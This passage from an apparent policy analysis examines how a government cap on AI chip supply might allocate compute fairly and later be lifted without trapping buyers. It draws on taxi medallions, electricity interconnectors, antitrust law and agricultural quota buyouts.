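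Letting companies leave chips idle would be a poor way to slow AI, because a company that hoards chips can continue its own research while holding back its competitors. The government could instead limit the research directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies could be required to spend all their compute on inference during a temporary pause. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year, though they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. Under limits like these, a rule against leaving chips idle would push those chips towards customers or safety research.

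The definition of use should include safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive, and in the baseline case it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, though these percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. A rule that counted only paying customers would penalise a lab for moving compute this way. A better rule would count work for customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse in full, and capability research only up to its legal limit.

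Some conflict would remain, because customers' payments fund more research and companies train new models on some of the output they produce for customers. Regulators may also want chips switched off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who claims no expertise, thinks the tools for checking what data centres do aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also make owners power down hardware that inspectors cannot verify. A use rule would have to exempt those chips, or owners would face two laws they could not both obey.

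### Forms of mandated access

A use rule leaves the owner free to choose its customers. Governments have several ways to limit that choice.

| Form | What the owner has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved percentage | Set aside a share of its chips for eligible users | Someone has to choose the users, and small shares may be useless |
| Non-discrimination | Offer competitors the same terms as similar customers | An owner that uses every chip itself has no similar customers |
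| Regulated price | Charge no more than a price the regulator sets | A low price attracts more users than there are chips, and some will sublet |
| Separation | Run its cloud and its AI models as independent businesses | The two businesses can no longer plan chips and models together |
| Public pool | Sell or lease chips to the government, which shares them out | The government needs a large budget and can favour its friends |

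A reserve needs a price rule, because the owner could otherwise charge so much that nobody took the reserved chips. With only a price rule, the owner could still turn customers away by claiming to have no spare capacity. Separation is the most drastic option, but it removes the motive for refusing competitors. An independent Google cloud business, for example, would gain nothing by protecting Google DeepMind. But separation would do little at Meta, which uses most of its chips itself.

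### Electricity cables between countries

Electricity interconnectors, the cables that join two countries' grids, show how access rules can work well. If a megawatt-hour costs €40 in one country and €60 in the other, the right to send it through the cable is worth €20. A power company in the €60 country might buy that right and leave it unused to keep cheap imports out.

European rules deal with this through a use-it-or-sell-it system. A company with a long-term physical right to send power through a cable tells the cable's operator the day before whether it will use that right. The operator sells any unused capacity and pays the company the proceeds. The company loses nothing by releasing capacity it does not need, and it cannot block imports by leaving capacity unused. It also has no reason to send power through the cable just to keep its right.

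The system depends on conditions that chips only partly meet. One megawatt-hour is much like another, and meters record exactly how much flows. EU law also generally separates the companies that run grids from those that generate and sell power. An owner could auction tomorrow's idle chips in the same way, and a buyer could use them to answer customers' questions. But a developer can't easily train a large model on chips it might lose the next day, so it needs a reserved block for months.

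In 2005 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Netherlands had discriminated against newcomers by giving its former electricity monopoly priority on cross-border cables for old import contracts. However, regulators can exempt new cables from some access rules when investors would not otherwise risk building them, as they did for BritNed, the cable between Britain and the Netherlands. The case for such exemptions is weaker for chips under a cap, because a duty to give others access cannot discourage production that the law already forbids. It could still discourage owners from building data centres or repairing old chips.

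### What American courts require

A start-up that a cloud company turns away might sue under antitrust law instead of waiting for an access rule, but two Supreme Court cases suggest it would usually lose.

Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own local networks, it refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry other suppliers' power to them over its lines. In 1973 the US Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Otter Tail had illegally used its monopoly to stop the towns from replacing it. The towns had no practical alternative to its lines, and the company already carried power for other customers.

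Verizon v. Trinko (2004) reached the opposite result. A telecommunications law required Verizon to share parts of its local phone network with competitors, and regulators had penalised it for handling their orders badly. A law firm that bought its phone service from one of those competitors sued under antitrust law. The court held that breaking the sharing rules did not in itself break antitrust law. It distinguished Otter Tail because Verizon had not sold these services to anyone until the law required it to.

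The court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and turn judges into central planners who set prices and terms. Some lower courts had ordered monopolists to share an "essential facility", meaning one that competitors could not reasonably duplicate. The Supreme Court neither accepted nor rejected that doctrine, but said it served no purpose where a regulator could already compel access.

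A cloud company that refuses to rent chips to a competitor looks more like Otter Tail than Verizon, since it already rents the same chips to others. But Otter Tail had a monopoly, while Google, the largest owner, holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. A start-up would have trouble proving that any single owner had monopoly power, even if every owner turned it away. Courts are therefore unlikely to impose a duty to give access, so the law that creates a cap should include one, with deadlines and penalties.

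### Results from public pools

The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with computing time from government agencies and companies. By 2025 it had supported several hundred research projects. Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits, which would pay for about 900 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip per hour. The task force that planned the full resource had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Even if all of that were spent renting chips at the same price, it would pay for about 20,000 at a time. The pilot helped university researchers, who rarely need more than a few hundred chips, but we can learn little from it about commercial competition.

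India's scheme is closer to what a new developer needs. By mid-2025, private companies had offered more than 34,000 processors. The government covered up to 40% of the cost for approved users, who paid less than a dollar an hour on average. The government allotted 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. In February 2026, Sarvam presented two language models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

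The Indian case shows that a public scheme can produce a new model developer, although Sarvam also had private investors and might have found chips elsewhere. India could expand its pool because factories were still making more chips. Under a cap, every chip in a public pool would mean one fewer for other users, and the same subsidy would pay for fewer hours as rents rose.

### A 10% reserve on a 100,000-chip cluster

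Suppose a law makes the owner of 100,000 H100s reserve 10,000 of them for newcomers. The airport rules suggest that these shouldn't be divided too finely. Thirty-eight companies initially qualified for America's refrigerant reserve. If that many shared the chips equally, each would get about 260. Five blocks of 2,000 chips, each for a year, would be more useful. Each block would provide about as much compute as India gave Sarvam.

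A developer could apply if it and its affiliates use fewer than 20,000 H100-equivalents and no large chip owner holds more than a fifth of its shares. Once accepted, it should keep its access until it uses perhaps 50,000, so that it isn't cut off as soon as it grows. The regulator should choose among applicants, because the owner might pick the weakest competitors. If newcomers want only three blocks, the owner could rent out the other 4,000 chips on short leases until someone applies for them.

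In the third year of the worked example, a chip rents for $2.50 an hour under the cap, compared with $1.41 without it. The table assumes that users pay for 7,008 hours on each of the 10,000 chips.

| Price per hour | Basis | Cost to the owner that year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Market rent under the cap | Nothing |
| $1.41 | Rent expected without the cap | $76 million |
| $0.80 | Running cost | $119 million |

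At the market rent, a reserve helps companies that owners would otherwise refuse, but not those that cannot afford the price. At $0.80, the owner earns no profit on these chips, though it would have earned some without the cap. The middle price is easier to justify because it removes only the scarcity rent. If the government already takes half of the extra rent through a yearly charge, the owner would owe no charge on the reserved chips, and its net cost would fall to $38 million.

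A discount of $1.09 an hour makes a block worth about $15 million a year to anyone who can sublet it, so the law should forbid subletting. It should also require newcomers to give back chips they leave idle. If there are more applicants than blocks, a lottery among those that pass a technical and financial check would be harder to influence than a contest judged by officials.

Newcomers should prove who they are, log their jobs, protect their models from theft and get approval for large runs, because even a modest reserve of compute could put a small developer over a legal limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, 2,000 H100s could perform that many in about six days, although real training runs are considerably slower. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also warns that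 companies can get around nearly any limit on AI research by using compute that nobody monitors effectively.

The owner's AI laboratory should have to meet the same conditions. Otherwise the owner could turn a competitor away on safety grounds while doing the same work itself. The detailed logs should go to the regulator, not the owner, which could use them to learn a competitor's plans. If the owner sees signs that a job is dangerous, it could suspend the job at once, but it should have to report the suspension within a day and let the regulator decide whether the job may resume.

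## Planning how the cap will be lifted

If a cap raises the price of chips, people who buy at the higher price will lose money when the government lifts the cap. Many of them will never have had a windfall to offset the loss. They will therefore oppose lifting the cap, even if the danger that justified it has passed.

### Tullock's transitional gains trap

In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the economist Gordon Tullock tried to explain why many programmes designed to help an industry do not seem to make anyone in it better off. His main example was taxi permits, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*.

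Suppose a city stops issuing taxi permits, and each existing permit starts to earn its owner an extra $10,000 a year. If investors want a 10% return, the permit will sell for about $100,000. The first owner can sell it and keep the whole gain. The next owner collects the same $10,000 a year but has paid $100,000 for it, which is an ordinary return. After enough sales, few permit owners earn more than a normal return, although passengers still pay higher fares. If the city then issues permits to everyone who wants one, the extra $10,000 disappears, and the loss of $100,000 falls on the current owner, who may have borrowed the money, rather than on the first owner, who sold years ago.

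A first owner who never sells also earns only a normal return on the permit's current value. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, guessed that an Arab prince was by then earning about the same return on his oil rights as on farmland in South Carolina. But a first owner who loses the permit has still gained overall, so the case for compensating him is much weaker than for the later buyer.

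Byrne, Oostdijk and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of the trap's severity in *The Transitional Gains Trap in Grandfathered Individual Transferable Quota Fisheries*. They take what holders have spent on quota, allow for the windfalls that offset it, and divide by the value of all quota. The result for Iceland's fishing quotas was 29% by 2016, so they concluded that the trap was not a major constraint there, though the figure varied by species and with their assumptions.

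Reform in Iceland was still a struggle. In 2025 a bill to change the quota system led to the longest debate in the history of Iceland's parliament, and the Speaker had to use a rare constitutional power to end it, according to The Reykjavík Grapevine's *Lessons for Iceland's climate future* (2025). A low score means that holders as a group would lose little of their own money, but they may still resist giving up their quota.

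### Why nobody buys the holders out

The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour draws an objection from the work of the economist Donald Wittman. If a restriction costs customers more than it earns the holders, customers could pay the holders to give it up, and everyone would be better off. Boudreaux recalls that the Nobel laureate George Stigler went further in a lecture and treated the absence of such a deal as proof that a regulation is efficient.

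That inference fails if something other than efficiency blocks the deal. The blog Offsetting Behaviour discusses Canada's dairy quotas. The government could abolish them, along with the tariffs that protect them, and fund a buyout with a temporary milk tax smaller than the resulting fall in price. The blog attributes the lack of progress to confused voters, who would notice the new tax more than the lower price. Farmers could exploit this by threatening a public campaign unless they got a bigger payout. A government also can't easily promise that it won't help the same farmers again later. One reader adds that a flat payment equal to the average holder's gain would leave about half of the quota holders worse off.

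Tullock thought governments created these gains by mistake. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, more cynically thinks politicians can benefit from them. Once the rents are part of an asset's price, its owners have a lot to lose, so they will support politicians who could remove the restriction but choose not to. *Randall G. Holcombe*, a review of his book on the subject, explains that vague rules help because they let officials trade leniency for support.

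Holcombe's theory shows how politicians could benefit from limiting supply, but it isn't evidence that they limit supply for this reason. The theory still matters for how a chip cap is worded. If a minister can extend the cap each year "as necessary", every large chip owner has a reason to keep the minister happy. A published test for when to lift the cap would leave them less to bargain over.

### A chip three years into the cap

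In the standard worked example, a chip three years into the cap has four good years left and is worth about $37,800. If the cap ended without warning and rents dropped at once to the level they would have reached without it, the chip would have one barely profitable year left and be worth about $1,600.

Rents would fall gradually after the cap ended, because factories can add only so many chips a year. If the stock of chips at the end of 2025 is counted as 100 units, about 67 of those were made that year. A cap of 10 new units a year would bring the stock to 130 after three years, ignoring wear, whereas without a cap, a stock that kept tripling every year would reach 2,700. Even if manufacturers had kept all their 2025 equipment ready, they could expand the capped stock by only about half in the first year after the cap ended. They would probably have closed or converted some of their idle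 lines, and new chips also need data centres and electricity.

Suppose rent stays at $2.50 an hour for a year after the cap ends, falls to $1.80 and then $1.20, and finally drops below running cost. The chip would be worth about $18,700, half its capped value. Its resale price would fall on the day of the announcement because buyers would expect lower rents later.

The loss hurts some owners more than others. A company that bought the chip for $21,500 before the cap has already collected about $35,700 in profit, so it loses only the rest of its windfall. A company that bought the chip for $37,800 the day before the announcement, and borrowed 75% of the price, owes nearly $10,000 more than the chip is worth.

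### New York's taxi medallions

A medallion is the metal plate that licenses a yellow cab in New York. The city introduced medallions in 1937, when too many drivers were competing for passengers during the Depression. The law let owners resell them. Jacobs (2022), in *Distressed Drivers*, gives approximate prices:

| Year | Price of a medallion |
|---|---|
| 1937 | $10 |
| 1950 | $5,000 |
| 1980 | $70,000 |
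| 1990 | $125,000 |
| 2004 | $200,000 |
| 2014 | Over $1 million |
| April 2015 | $600,000 |
| 2018 | $160,000 |

Official figures are similar. New York City Council's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force* (2020) puts one class of medallion at $1.16 million in March 2014 and the average for all classes at $164,518 in November 2019.

Jacobs interviewed a driver called Alix, who bought a medallion in 2006 for $385,000, all of it borrowed. When the price rose above $500,000, Alix's lender let him borrow another $100,000 against the medallion. The city then gave Uber full permission to operate in 2013 and admitted its competitor Lyft a year later. Yellow cab rides fell from nearly 500,000 a day at the start of 2012 to around 350,000 a day at the start of 2016.

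When a New York taxi medallion cost about $250,000, Kay argued in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that the city could no longer deregulate its cabs because this would wipe out owners' savings. The city never abolished medallions. But new technology let passengers order cars by phone, and medallions lost most of their value because the limit did not cover those cars. A chip cap could lose its effect in the same way, at a time no legislature had chosen, if someone designed a processor that the cap's definition did not cover.

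Scarcity explains only part of the 2014 medallion price. Rosenthal, a New York Times reporter, found that lenders had made risky loans to drivers who often did not understand the terms, and that some industry leaders had deliberately overpaid for medallions to push up prices. According to Jacobs, regulators had exempted some large lenders from a rule requiring a 20% down payment. The city also profited from the boom by selling 350 more medallions in 2014 for $359 million, just over $1 million each. Uber was already taking passengers from cabs by then.

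More than 950 owners went bankrupt. By August 2022, about 3,000 drivers owed an average of $550,000, according to the Associated Press' *New York City announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers* (2022). After protests and a hunger strike, the city agreed a deal with the largest lender that cut each loan to $200,000. The city paid $30,000 of that and guaranteed the rest. Drivers would repay the remaining $170,000 over 25 years at just over 7% interest, according to New York Focus' *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (2024). The City of New York said the deal capped monthly payments at $1,234, down from an average of $2,200.

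In February 2025 the city's taxi commissioner told the council that 2,034 owners had received $471 million in debt relief through this scheme and a smaller one before it (citymeetings.nyc, *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program*, 2025). The commissioner also reported that the city had spent $65.7 million on grants and set aside $50 million for defaults, and that owners of 419 medallions were at least 90 days behind on their new loans. Some drivers received no relief because their lenders refused to take part.

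Compensating owners in full for the fall from $1 million to $160,000 on all 13,587 medallions would have cost about $11.4 billion, roughly a hundred times what the city spent or set aside. It would also have rewarded people who had helped to inflate the price, and owners who got their medallions cheaply decades earlier. Helping indebted owners with six medallions or fewer was a much better use of the money, but the help came eight years after the price peaked.

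### What buyouts have cost

Some governments have paid to end restrictions on farming. The United States had limited the sale of peanuts and tobacco through quotas since the 1930s and 1940s, and Australian states had controlled the price and supply of drinking milk.

| Restriction removed | Payment | Total cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dairy, 2000 | About 46 Australian cents per litre of drinking milk delivered in 1998–99, and less for other milk, over eight years | About A$1.7 billion | Milk buyers, through a levy of 11 cents a litre |
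| US peanuts, 2002 | 11 cents per pound of quota a year for five years | About $1.3 billion | Taxpayers |
| US tobacco, 2004 | $7 per pound to quota owners and $3 to growers, over ten years | About $10 billion | Tobacco manufacturers and importers |

The Australian buyout closely resembles the Canadian proposal, so voters' dislike of a milk tax need not prevent a buyout. The peanut buyout lends some support to the fear that one payment leads to another, because the law that ended the quotas also gave peanut growers new subsidies. The tobacco buyout paid owners at the same rate whether they had bought their quota recently or inherited it from a grandparent who got it for free. This rule was simple, but wasteful if the aim was to protect people who had paid for their quota.

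Ireland removed its restriction on taxi licences with very little compensation. Licences in Dublin had been selling for up to about IR£90,000 (€114,000). The government planned to give existing owners extra licences, which they could sell to newcomers. Kay calls this plan ingenious, but the Irish High Court struck it down in October 2000. A month later the government opened the trade to any qualified driver, and the number of taxis in Dublin roughly tripled in about two years. Owners went on strike and demanded compensation, and the state eventually offered €3,000 to €15,000 to those in severe hardship. A government can therefore remove a restriction without buying out the owners, although in this case a court had left it little choice.

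A chip buyout would be much larger. If rents fell gradually, as in the example above, each three-year-old chip would lose about $19,000 in value, and compensating owners for 16 million H100-equivalents would cost about $305 billion. A government could copy the Australian levy and charge $5,000 on each new chip. Buyers would still pay far less per chip than they did under the cap. At the 2025 sales rate of 13 million H100-equivalents a year, the levy would raise the money in under five years. But most of it would go to companies that had already made a large profit from the cap. Paying only owners who had bought chips at capped prices, and subtracting what they had earned since, would be fairer and much cheaper.

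### Why waiting helps with chips

Announcing the end of the cap in advance reduces chip owners' losses because chips wear out, after seven years in the example. With two years' notice, the three-year-old chip loses about $17,000 of its value instead of $36,000, even if rents collapse as soon as the cap ends. With four years' notice, it loses no value from the change because it will have worn out by then. New York's taxi medallions never wear out, so waiting another fifty years would not have made it easier to remove that cap.

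However, as the old chips wear out, more of the working chips belong to people who paid the higher price under the cap. Suppose there are 100 old chips, factories add 10 a year at the full price under the cap, and owners sell 20 of the old ones. After three years, 50 of the 130 chips, or 38%, belong to someone who paid a price that assumed the cap would last. After seven years the old chips have worn out, and every working chip belongs to such a buyer, apart from any that holders could buy at the old price. Since waiting for the first holders' chips to wear out isn't enough, buyers need to know when the cap will end before they agree a price.

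The risk of a medallion-style trap comes mainly from rights to future chips. A permanent right to buy one chip a year for $21,500, when such chips are worth $58,000, yields $36,500 a year. The right would not lose value with age, and at a 10% discount rate it would sell for about $365,000. Anyone who bought it at that price would be in Alix's position.

| Right to buy one chip a year at the old price | Value at the start | Value after five years |
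|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $365,000 | $365,000 |
| Permanent, with a 10% chance each year that the government ends it | $164,000 | $164,000, if it still exists |
| Ends after ten years | $224,000 | $138,000 |
| Ends after five years | $138,000 | Nothing |
| Shrinks by a fifth each year | $122,000 | $40,000 |

### Designs that avoid the trap

The law could set an expiry date for the whole cap. If everyone believes the cap will end after three years, a buyer pays about $30,800 for a new chip at the start instead of $58,000, and earns a normal return even if scarcity rents collapse on the final day. But this depends on people believing the date will hold, and chip owners would have a strong incentive to get it extended. Just before the deadline, a four-year extension would add about $36,000 to the value of each three-year-old chip, or $3.6 billion for an owner of 100,000. Owners would lobby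 hard for it, and they might be joined by people with good reasons to think AI was still too dangerous. The law could allow an extension but place a heavy charge on any scarcity rent collected after the original date. Owners would then have less reason to lobby, and the cap could still be extended on safety grounds.

A fixed date also gives manufacturers a reason to stockpile. They could build up half-finished chips and complete them all in the first month after the cap is lifted. That would bring rents down quickly for customers, but a cautious government would want to avoid such a sudden jump in the world's compute.

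The government could lease rights to buy new chips for five years and let a fifth of them expire each year, so that no single expiry date matters very much. Leases fail when holders come to expect renewal, as they do with Heathrow's slots and American refrigerant allowances, which mostly go back to the same companies when they expire. A chip law should therefore give current holders no preference when a lease ends. Data-centre builders would object that a five-year right is too short to finance a building that lasts for decades. Their objection would be reasonable in remote places, where a data centre without new chips has few other uses.

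**Yearly shrinkage of grandfathered shares.** If each holder's share shrinks by a fifth every year, the holder keeps about a third of it after five years, and the government can offer the rest to newcomers. This avoids a sudden loss of rights, but rents stay high because no more chips are produced. The newcomers can also become the next group of trapped buyers. If they buy permanent rights at auction, they will have a stronger claim to compensation than the original holders did, because they paid the full price. The rights they buy should therefore shrink or expire too.

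**A stated no-compensation rule.** The government could state in every right that the right may end at any time without compensation. An article from the Cato Institute describes evidence that buyers take such risks into account. In the early 1990s, at 5% interest, the income from leasing out a New York taxi medallion forever was worth $240,000, but medallions sold for only $100,000. By these figures, buyers acted as if they had roughly a 6% chance each year of losing the income for good. The article concludes that fairness did not require compensating owners, because the price they paid reflected the risk, and that investors could protect themselves by holding other investments too.

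The second part of this argument applies better to a hyperscaler than to a taxi driver whose only asset is a medallion. A small cloud company whose only assets are the chips it rents out is more like the driver. The medallion boom also shows that buyers can stop worrying about the risk just when it is growing.

A promise not to compensate owners is also hard for a government to keep. Taxi medallion owners lost their claims in court, but New York still paid towards their debts. A rule against compensation will be most credible if the law also provides modest hardship help, for small owners only, so that a later government has an option between a full bailout and nothing. An international cap has a further problem, because some investment treaties let foreign owners seek compensation even if national law rules it out.

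Raising the cap in steps lets rents fall slowly and gives factories time to expand. It also lets officials see how developers use each increase before allowing the next. Kay doubts that phasing out a restriction on taxis would work, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value, so existing operators could suffer large losses while supply barely grows. This is less of a problem for chips. They always lose value, but companies still buy them for the money the chips earn in the meantime.

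The greater danger is that the steps are too small. If the limit starts at 10 units a year and rises by 20% annually, factories add only about 36 units to a stock of 100 in three years. Demand could easily grow faster than that, and rents would then rise while the cap was being lifted. Officials should watch rents as well as output, and publish in advance how large the steps will be if rents don't fall. Holders would benefit from every delay, so the body that assesses the danger from AI should decide whether to pause the increases. Each pause should expire unless that body renews it and publishes its reasons.

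None of these designs protects a buyer who has borrowed too much. Bank regulators could tell lenders to value chips at what they would be worth without a cap. A 75% loan on a new chip would then be about $16,100 instead of $43,500, and a borrower would be much less likely to end up owing more than the chip could earn. But the buyer would have to put up the other $41,900 itself. Google could do that easily but a start-up probably couldn't, so the rule would make the cap easier to lift but also make it harder for newcomers to enter while the cap lasts.
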